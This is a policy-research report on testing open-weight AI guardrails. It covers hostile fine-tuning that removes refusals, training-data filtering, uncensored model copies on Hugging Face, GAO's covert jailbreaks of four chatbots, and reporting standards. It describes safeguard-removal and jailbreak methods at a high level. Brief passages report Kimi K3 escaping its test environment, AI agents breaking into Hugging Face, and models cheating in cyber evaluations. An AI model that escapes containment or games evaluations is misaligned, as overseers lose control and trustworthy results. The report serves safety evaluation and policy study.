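Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering can reveal risks from prompt attacks that nobody has tried yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two kinds of hostile fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five input attacks. They then repeated the comparison with a UK AISI attack known only to the team members from the institute. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models.

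A short fine-tuning test can therefore serve as a cautious estimate of how well prompt attacks might do, including on a closed model if the developer allows fine-tuning. The result had to be tested because a fine-tuning run with only 128 examples could have missed knowledge that a clever prompt would bring out, even though fine-tuning gives an attacker more power than prompting. It seems to have missed some on five models.

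Results from tampering also improved forecasts. The researchers used each model's results on four attacks to predict its worst result under other input attacks. The correlation was 0.77 when they used only input attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering. Squaring those figures shows that the forecasts explained about 59% and 69% of the variation.

All 65 models descend from one Llama model, and most are successive versions of the same eight experiments, so they are not independent cases and the results could look quite different for another family of models. The evidence on refusals is thinner still, because it comes from only nine models. Tampering overcame the refusals of all the safety-trained models and tended to work better than input attacks, but in so small a sample the researchers found no clear evidence that the success of one reliably predicts the success of the other.

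### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Che and colleagues tried to recover suppressed knowledge. OpenAI went further before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It took the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with about 120 billion parameters, and tried to make it as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work.

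The team assumed an adversary who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking challenges with software tools.

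The team compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 trained not to refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would therefore also be below "High".

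In one biology test, the released model scored zero on long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.ai, 2026) uses the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed. It cites evidence that this gap widens as models get larger, which would make refusal rates less and less informative about what a released model could be used for.

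On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model was slightly better than o3 on one and worse on the others. It fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The hacking version was hardly better than the original gpt-oss. The original had never refused the cyber tasks, so the team had no refusals to remove, and most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would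 probably attract attention.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models without substantially advancing them, and that its marginal risk was small. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and it chose the tests and the threshold. But the team fine-tuned only gpt-oss, not the competing open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous in comparison.

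The team acknowledges that focusing on marginal risk can make every release look acceptable while the overall danger grows, if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. The cyber findings also became outdated quickly. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack, although in a different test environment.

OpenAI may also have underestimated what an adversary could do with gpt-oss. It used a fairly small set of specialist training data and simple software tools, and it did not try training the model on the hazardous material it had filtered out of the original training data.

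### Models that never learned the material

Unlearning and refusal training both start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Developers can instead filter the training data to keep the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this protection survives tampering. The team came from UK AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group.

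Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same design. Every model was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but for some the text was filtered. This gives much better evidence about the effects of filtering than comparing finished products from different companies, which differ in far more than their data.

The filter first searched every document for terms associated with hazardous biology. In the strict version, the team discarded any document with at least two such terms, which removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of training and 9% from the final stage. In the milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents for the final stage and restored many of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

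The team also found that someone who knows no biology can score 46% on the WMDP-Bio test by always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

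The 46% figure also affects how to read the results of Che and colleagues. When a tampered model's score rises from 26% to 57%, some of the increase may come from restored test-taking habits rather than restored knowledge of biology. But those habits could not easily explain scores of 65 or 70%, so most of the methods in the table probably did leave knowledge in the model.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on biology papers about the subjects they had filtered out. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, typically fail within a few hundred steps. The claim of a more than tenfold gain comes from comparing these amounts of fine-tuning, so it does not mean that the models are ten times safer.

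The filtered models also gained no knowledge of hazardous biology when the team fine-tuned them on ordinary encyclopedia text. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. A company that adapts a model for its own work could therefore remove such a safeguard by accident.

AISI rates training-data curation and audits with full access to the model among the most important techniques for managing open-weight models. AISI helped produce the filtering study, so its rating is not independent support for that study's result.

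### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data, but with less apparent effect. It removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. The two models did about equally well on biology after the team removed their refusals.

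The two filters differed greatly. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a subject almost completely and accepted losing many harmless documents. OpenAI left about half of the text in the datasets it reduced, which may be plenty for a large model to learn from. The comparison with o4-mini is also indirect, since the two models differ in other ways. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the success of filtering may depend on the details of how a developer does it, and adds that developers rarely publish those details.

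Filtering seems to work for detailed scientific knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small part of its training data. It works less well for simple tendencies such as trying to comply with a harmful request or writing abusive text, which requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, trained on data without toxic content, and found that these models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

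Filtering is difficult for cyber offence because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether a capable model could work out missing knowledge from the harmless material that remains.

### Declining to use knowledge and lacking it

A model that refuses a biology question and a model that cannot answer it may look equally safe in a prompt test until someone removes the refusal. In the gpt-oss test, the model had the knowledge, and its score on the threat questions rose from zero to above the expert baseline when the refusal was removed.

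Suppressing knowledge after training gives a result somewhere between the two. The model answers badly, as if it lacked the knowledge, but a small change can bring the knowledge back. The studies by Che and O'Brien and their colleagues show fairly clearly how suppressed knowledge differs from knowledge the model never had.

| What the tester does | Knowledge suppressed after training | Knowledge filtered from the data |
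|---|---|---|
| Asks biology questions directly | Low scores | Low scores |
| Fine-tunes on unrelated text | Circuit breaking quickly fails | Little or no change |
| Fine-tunes on the subject | Most methods fail within 16 steps | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps |
| Supplies the facts in the prompt | Circuit breaking still blocks good answers | The model answers well |
| Fine-tunes and supplies the facts | The model answers well | The model answers well |

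The fourth row shows the main gap in filtering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models each one with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models used the passages successfully. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge could therefore still use it if a search tool or the user supplies it.

How much this helps an attacker is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the information with a search tool could read it without a model. But a model can also explain a technical text or combine several sources, so someone who needed that help would gain more from the model than from search alone.

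Circuit breaking covers this gap, and adding it to a filtered model protected better than either method alone. No combination withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts. The team also tried teaching models false information about the subject, on the theory that this would make the truth harder to learn. This training brought no clear benefit, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the models' scores on the real test.

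### Budget, data and skill

The result of a tampering test depends on how much effort the tester makes, and the three teams' efforts differed widely. Che and colleagues used at most 128 examples, O'Brien and colleagues used two specialised chips for about 17 hours, and OpenAI assumed a budget in the millions. At a rental price of $4 per chip per hour, the computing for the 17-hour attacks would have cost less than $150.

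O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP tests and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise to assemble. This argument is reasonable where good data is scarce, but it offers little reassurance about knowledge already in published textbooks and papers.

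Concordia AI and Z.ai divide potential attackers into four groups, from ordinary users who never alter the weights to organisations with resources like a developer's. They warn against considering each group separately, since ordinary users can download a model that a skilled team has altered. A tampering test limited to a typical user's skills would therefore underestimate the risk from that user.

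Studies are difficult to compare for the same reason. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that researchers use different attacks, assume different attackers and score results differently. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine tampering attacks to 21 open-weight models. Using the same tests makes rankings more meaningful, though a developer who knows the nine attacks can prepare for them.

Tamper-resistant training is especially prone to this problem. It is meant to make a finished model's safeguards survive later changes, but developers often test it against the kind of fine-tuning they had in mind. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that defences built to resist fine-tuning can be defeated by simpler changes that require no further training. The researchers propose a defence against both kinds of change and recommend that evaluators test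 both. Even filtering had mixed results. O'Brien and colleagues found that disturbing a filtered model's internal activity was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but not on the harder version of the test.

Concordia AI and Z.ai call worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on what someone could extract from a model. That claim is too strong, because a better-funded attacker might extract more than the testers did. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make undoing them expensive.

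## What happens after release, and what a guardrail test is then good for

People who want an open-weight model with its refusals removed rarely have to do it themselves, because others have already published the altered weights. Several researchers have tried to count these copies on Hugging Face.

### Counting the modified copies

The largest count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. The company searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that hold the files of a model or dataset). GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

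That left 12,360 repositories, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held original models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and 8,164 held compressed copies of such models. Another 547 held merged models, which combine the weights of several models, and 178 held harmful training data. Because most of the repositories held compressed copies, the 3,471 originals are a better guide to the number of different models than the total. No person checked GPT-5's decisions, so the error rate is unknown. The search left out private copies and other hosting sites.

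Simpler searches give similar totals. In his late 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" returned about 7,000 models. Sokhansanj (2025) studied 8,608 models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, according to 10a Labs.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, inferred which models were uncensored from their connections to other models and datasets. A model fine-tuned on data known to be harmful, for example, was probably uncensored even if its description did not say so. Starting from 1,218 labelled models, they identified 11,598 uncensored models among 17,104. They tested a random sample of 84 of these and all were uncensored, which implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about 4% of the identifications were wrong.

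| Source | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Casper | Search for two words, late 2025 | About 7,000 |
| CBS News | Search for "abliterated", 2026 | More than 8,000 |
| Sokhansanj | Study of Hugging Face repositories, 2025 | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Inference from links between models and datasets | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Keywords, selected accounts and sorting by GPT-5 | 12,360, including 3,471 originals |

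These figures do not form a trend, because the researchers used different methods and counted different things. Lin and colleagues include models that never had guardrails. Their most downloaded example, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is an ordinary model that Mistral published without guardrails, and it has more than 19 million downloads. Most people who downloaded it were probably not looking for a model with its safeguards removed.

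10a Labs' own data do show growth. Until October 2025, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month. Then someone released a tool that automated the work, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. 10a Labs traced just over half of the new models in early 2026 to the tool, which leaves roughly 150 a month. Some of those may also have come from the tool, since 10a Labs could not identify the method behind every model.

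Compressed copies make the models harder to remove from circulation. Each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, but one producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800, and the rest average just under two. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies. 10a Labs concludes that removing an original does little to reduce availability, and that action against the few large redistributors would do more.

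One of those three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs believes that downstream copies persist but gives no count. A count would help readers judge how much removing a large redistributor achieves.

### From copies to misuse

A published copy may have thousands of users or none. Sokhansanj found that 5% of providers accounted for more than 60% of downloads, but downloads are only a rough guide to use. One person can download a model many times, and another can download it once and share it with a whole company. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that developers also cannot monitor use on people's own computers.

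Applications built on the models give some indication of what people use the models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, because they could serve legitimate or harmful ends. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, and nine applications were dedicated malware generators. Users had given the applications an average of about seven stars each, which suggests that many had little following, though criminals have no reason to endorse them publicly.

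Investigators who start from the harm can provide stronger evidence. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which combats child sexual abuse material online and has found that offenders prefer open-source models for making such images. Offline use is hard to detect. This is evidence of serious misuse of image generators, but CAISI tests language models.

Some people also have good reasons to want fewer refusals. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's investigators turned to open-weight models because the guardrails on Claude models had blocked their analysis as a suspected attack. Those open-weight models may not have been uncensored, but the case shows why a security team might choose one that is.

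### Changes that nobody makes to remove a guardrail

A model in ordinary use can also differ from the one a government tested, probably most often because it has been quantized, meaning its weights are stored in fewer bits. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about four gigabytes at four bits, which is small enough for many laptops. Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 256 for eight bits, so a typical 4-bit copy is a rougher approximation of the original model than the 8-bit (FP8) version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested.

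Rounding the weights slightly changes the probability of each possible next word. This should make little difference when a model almost always refuses a request, but if the model is nearly evenly split between refusing and answering, a small change could make either one more likely. A tester can measure the effect by giving the original and rounded models the same requests several times.

Sokhansanj found that compressed (4-bit) versions of modified models were widespread, but that the full-precision and 16-bit versions had the most downloads. Compressed copies may therefore not account for most use. The download figures also suggest that 10a Labs goes too far in arguing that a model is not really available to application developers at scale until someone has compressed and re-posted it.

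Fine-tuning for an ordinary purpose can change a model more than quantization does. A bank that trains an open-weight model on its customer-service records creates new weights that no government has tested. O'Brien and colleagues found that harmless encyclopedia text could undo one safeguard, so the bank might weaken a guardrail without noticing. Its staff would have to repeat the refusal tests on their own version to find out.

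A model with the same weights can behave differently when a different company hosts it. Amazon, Microsoft and specialist companies such as Together AI and Fireworks offer open-weight models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Each can add filters, write a system prompt and choose a level of quantization. The security company Mindgard told CBS News that it got past Kimi K2.6's refusals by interfering with the model's system instructions. A host that rewrites those instructions for an innocent reason might therefore also change how often the model refuses.

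### RAND's review of 37 model families

Before publishing the weights, developers could test how well their safeguards survive such changes, but few seem to do so. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, published the review in May.

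The authors argue that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, do not account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches suited to those risks, numbered PE1 to PE4. Only one family met all four. Most families, at least 19, met none, so at most 17 met some but not all.

The one family may be gpt-oss. Casper, who co-wrote the RAND review, and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. The identification is only an inference, and it assumes that one of the four approaches requires such a test. That requirement would fit Casper's argument elsewhere that a realistic assessment of an open-weight model has to include tampering.

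Even OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss lacked clear published criteria for deciding whether a model reached the company's "High" level of capability, according to a review by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI said it decided holistically, considering test results, threat models and available safeguards, among other things. Outsiders can therefore read the test results but can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

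*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) similarly found no public sign that leading developers of open-weight models ran rigorous safety evaluations, and it recommends testing each model with and without its safeguards. Some developers may have kept their test results private, but a company choosing a model cannot rely on results it has not seen.

### Ordinary users

Measuring a guardrail may seem pointless if anyone can remove it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) that a federal test could be obsolete within days, because people will fine-tune a published model, quantize it and add tools to it. The test could still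 give users a false sense of official approval, he argues.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that the ordinary use of these models carries foreseeable risks, regardless of what criminals do with altered copies. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, cites Kimi K3, which cybersecurity researchers say escaped its test environment. The incident shows that an open-weight model can take unsafe actions when it works as an agent, although it did not involve a break-in at another company.

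MacCarthy's argument is strong for people who run a model as published. Someone who uses a model to sort email has no reason to remove its safeguards, and a test of its resistance to hidden instructions is directly relevant to that person's risk. New versions appear quickly, as Oktenli says, but they do not change the original file, so a test of that file remains accurate for everyone who still uses it with similar settings.

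The number of people who use the original is harder to establish. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models of all kinds by 2025. 10a Labs' 12,360 repositories would be about 0.6% of that total. Repository counts are a poor measure of use, but the comparison gives no reason to think that most people run uncensored copies.

A refusal score is less reassuring about ordinary users who want harmful help. They can download an altered copy of the model without technical skill, and some applications will install one for them. The published model's refusals may still stop people who ask on impulse or do not know that other versions exist, but nobody has measured how many such people there are.

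### Hosting companies

Hosts and businesses can use a guardrail test to decide what safeguards to add to a model. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 harmful requests and another answers 90. If a filter blocks nine out of ten harmful answers from either model, three would get through from the first and nine from the second. A host that knew only the filter's success rate could not tell how much harmful material its service would produce.

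Oktenli would rather have testers examine the deployed system, including its tools, permissions and network access. That would give a business better evidence about its own product. But the business could not build and test a finished product with every available model before choosing one, so it would still need test results for the published weights.

Some hosts deliberately offer models with fewer safeguards. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model. Other people then published 73 more copies of it. A government test of the original Mistral model would be a poor guide to how the uncensored version behaves, though Venice.ai's customers know they are paying for a model without the usual refusals.

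Hosts are also easier for governments to reach than individual users. MacCarthy wants the United States to ban models that fail a safety assessment, and argues that it could enforce the ban through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. Critics reply that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only people who obey the law.

Both sides have a point, because a ban would probably keep a dangerous model out of most American businesses but would do much less to stop an attacker who had already saved a copy or could find one abroad. A ban would work best if the government tested the model before publication, when there were no copies to find.

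### Determined attackers

The published version's refusal rate is almost irrelevant for attackers who are willing to alter a model or look for an altered copy. Cappos's criticism is fair on this point, because a government that reported only how often GLM-5.2 refused would be describing an obstacle these attackers can avoid.

Tests of what the model can do are still useful, because an attacker who removes its refusals gains access to those capabilities. Tampering tests are even more useful. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI's tampering tests contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The argument that tests inform release decisions therefore holds for both kinds of test, but not for a refusal rate on its own.

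MacCarthy also argues that closed models can lose their safeguards. Gomes cites a study by Qi and colleagues that compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on as few as ten hostile examples for less than $0.20. The method also worked on Llama 2, whose weights are public. Developers who let customers fine-tune a closed model can expose it to the same kind of attack.

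The provider of a closed model has more ways to respond. It can inspect the training data, test the customer's version, or withdraw the service. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had banned accounts that used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It could do this only because the conversations took place on its own system. MacCarthy's other example is distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. This can produce a new model without safeguards, but the closed model's safeguards stay in place.

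The comparison is a good reason for governments to test closed models after fine-tuning too, but it does not make an open-weight model's refusal score any more informative about what determined attackers could do.

### The industry letter and the American testing framework

The US government has focused on capabilities rather than guardrails. An executive order of June 2026 gave a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

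Under President Trump's executive order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing system.

While agencies were working out the details, some officials considered restrictions on open-weight models. The technology industry objected in a letter dated July 24, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 70 companies signed at first, and the list later grew to over 200 organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Hugging Face, GitHub and Venice.

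The letter's signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that openness lets more people find and fix weaknesses. They also warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, but they support evaluation and red-teaming.

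Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. He favours mandatory government safety reviews for both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Both sides have commercial interests in the dispute, since many of the signatories host open-weight models or sell the equipment to run them, while Anthropic sells closed models.

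On August 4, administration officials told AI companies that the voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models, according to two unnamed sources cited by Reuters that day in *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (carried by CNA). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source and does not restrict open models after their release.

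The position soon began to shift. On August 5, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials said adding open-weight models was under consideration. By August 13, the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier capability, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the* (2026), which credits WIRED. The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports, so outsiders could not check whether it had changed.

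Removable guardrails are a weak reason for this exclusion. The order calls for a test of cyber capability, and a model that can break into a network can still do so after someone removes its refusals. Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model because the developer cannot recall it afterwards.

The framework depends on voluntary cooperation, which Chinese developers may not offer. Joseph Hoefer, a policy adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. CAISI can still download and test such models after release.

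However, the public may not see the results. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). It had no permanent leader, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results from the voluntary framework.

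### Proposals in Congress and the EU's rules

Five Democratic senators asked President Trump in August to work with Congress on a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight in a civilian agency, where it "can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

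Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, according to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to Gomes, the European Commission uses 10^23 operations as one indication that a model is general-purpose.

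These thresholds catch large original models better than altered copies. A person who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and Gomes argues that removing guardrails takes too little computing to qualify. The tampering experiments support this. By a common rule of thumb, fine-tuning takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks used 300 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, or about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which is roughly one eight-thousandth of the Commission's lower figure.

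## How audit results should be reported

Companies, hosts and legislators can use a guardrail test only if they know what the testers did. But the details that let a developer check a failure may also help an attacker repeat it. GAO, the congressional audit office, had to weigh this trade-off in 2026 after covertly testing four closed chatbots, and it published much less about its methods than CAISI had about its methods for testing GLM-5.2.

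### The covert test of four chatbots

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO to find out how people could misuse commercial AI tools. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), and GAO made its report (GAO-27-108814) public on November 18. GAO used survey and web-traffic data to choose four widely used American platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators posed as ordinary users and randomly assigned two platforms to each of two scenarios. In one, the attacker wanted to kill or injure many people with a bomb. In the other, the aim was to damage the economy by attacking the power grid.

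All four platforms refused at first, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, MeriTalk (2026) reports. They assembled plans from the answers, outside sources and their own experience, then checked the plans by consulting experts and visiting sites. GAO judged the plans largely viable, but IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that they contained errors, including inaccurate maps. GAO did not assess whether a real attack would succeed.

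GAO labelled the platforms A to D and did not reveal which one produced which plan. It described the general kinds of jailbreak its investigators used but withheld the prompts. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) gives only the model family for the versions tested, such as Claude 4 and the GPT-5 series, and a family can include several models. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* quotes Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, describing a "rigorous internal debate" over whether to release the work at all.

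GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons among the platforms. GAO tested each platform on one scenario. A single success is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate above 5%, so the test shows that each service could fail but does not measure how often.

Readers therefore lose less than they might expect when a report leaves out the services' names. They already know that all four services failed, and identifying platform A might lead them to compare a bombing scenario with a grid scenario as though the two were equally hard. But an anonymous report on an open-weight model would be nearly useless, because a company needs to know which file to avoid or protect.

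Reporting the time only as "less than 12 hours" loses more information, because it could mean 20 minutes or 11 hours, and search time is one of the few measures that still distinguish models when testers can break all of them. GAO noted that the time would vary with the topic and the user's experience, which is a reason to publish the tester's experience along with the exact time.

### What the companies could check

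AP reports that Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but told GAO it could not verify the findings. In a letter quoted by Scripps News, Anthropic asked for any further detail GAO could share "so that we can reproduce the results" and possibly strengthen its safeguards. The request is reasonable because, without the prompts and the exact model version, a developer may not be able to tell which guardrails failed or whether a later update has fixed the problem. GAO could share these details privately.

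Anthropic also objected that GAO had not compared its results with what the same people could have done without a chatbot. This baseline is necessary to measure uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a user already knows or could easily find. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of its investigation, according to IBTimes UK.

OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators already knew or found elsewhere. The company reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. FedScoop reports that OpenAI thought three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and that the newer model refused the prompts behind them.

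A report should state how many responses broke the rules and what the testers could do with all the responses together. Three rule-breaking responses out of 325 is less than 1%, which sounds low, but the full set may still give the testers a viable attack plan. They may need only a few harmful answers, or they may build a plan from many answers that each look harmless.

OpenAI's replay is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra would pass a new test, because attackers would adapt their requests to the new model. The replay also can't confirm or refute GAO's original finding, because it tested a different model.

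Google likewise pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, replied that its moderation varies by account and that the paid American accounts GAO used pose less risk than free or foreign ones. If so, GAO may have faced weaker guardrails than some other users would. One company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended, and two removed parts of the chat histories. GAO could not determine whether those removals were safety measures or errors.

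### What a report should state

Most of these disputes are about facts that a tester can easily record. Testers can record the same facts for open and closed models, though some matter more for one than the other.

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The exact weights, their precision and who hosted them | Another copy or host may produce a different refusal rate |
| The safeguards switched on, the system prompt and the type of account | A filter may have been responsible for some refusals |
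| The kinds of request, the attacks tried, and the time, money and skill spent | A failure after ten minutes means something different from a failure after a week |
| The number of requests, the attempts at each, and an interval | Three failures in 30 are weaker evidence than 300 in 3,000 |
| Who or what graded the answers, and how accurately | False alarms can outnumber real failures |
| Whether the tester altered the weights, and with what data and budget | Refusals that stop ordinary users may not stop someone who can change the model |
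| What the tester left out | Readers may otherwise assume that the model passed |
| The dates of the test and of the model version | Services change, and people find new attacks on old models |

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers most of this list, but it omits the number of biology questions and the accuracy of its graders. It also lists capability scores in a table with margins of error but shows the compliance rates only in charts.

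A model's name does not fully identify its weights, because a developer can replace the files on a hosting page and keep the name. To identify the weights they tested, testers can publish a checksum, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. Testers outside the company cannot calculate a checksum for a closed service, so they have to report the test date and the provider's version label instead.

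Testers should also flag changes since their last report. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship, it warned readers not to compare the scores directly with those from the DeepSeek evaluation because it had added questions since then. The later joint report on Kimi K3 had no such warning about GLM-5.2's two different ExploitBench scores.

### Official guidance on benchmarks

In January 2026, NIST issued draft guidance that supports many of these items, although it was written mainly for tests of capability. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, which covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual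 questions as well as totals, release transcripts, and qualify their claims.

The Princeton researchers asked NIST to go further and recommend that testers report repeated runs, worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures. Severity matters because a compliance rate counts an insulting message and usable weapons advice as one failure each. A model's rate could therefore improve while its worst answers became more dangerous.

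Two of NIST's suggestions, reporting results for each question and sharing transcripts, are hard to apply to guardrail tests. A list of the exact questions a model answered would reveal its weak spots, and a transcript of a successful jailbreak contains both the attack and the harmful answer. Testers could publish results by subject and transcripts of refusals, and give the rest to the developer. Whatever they publish, they need to keep full transcripts, because a score alone may not show that a model cheated. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

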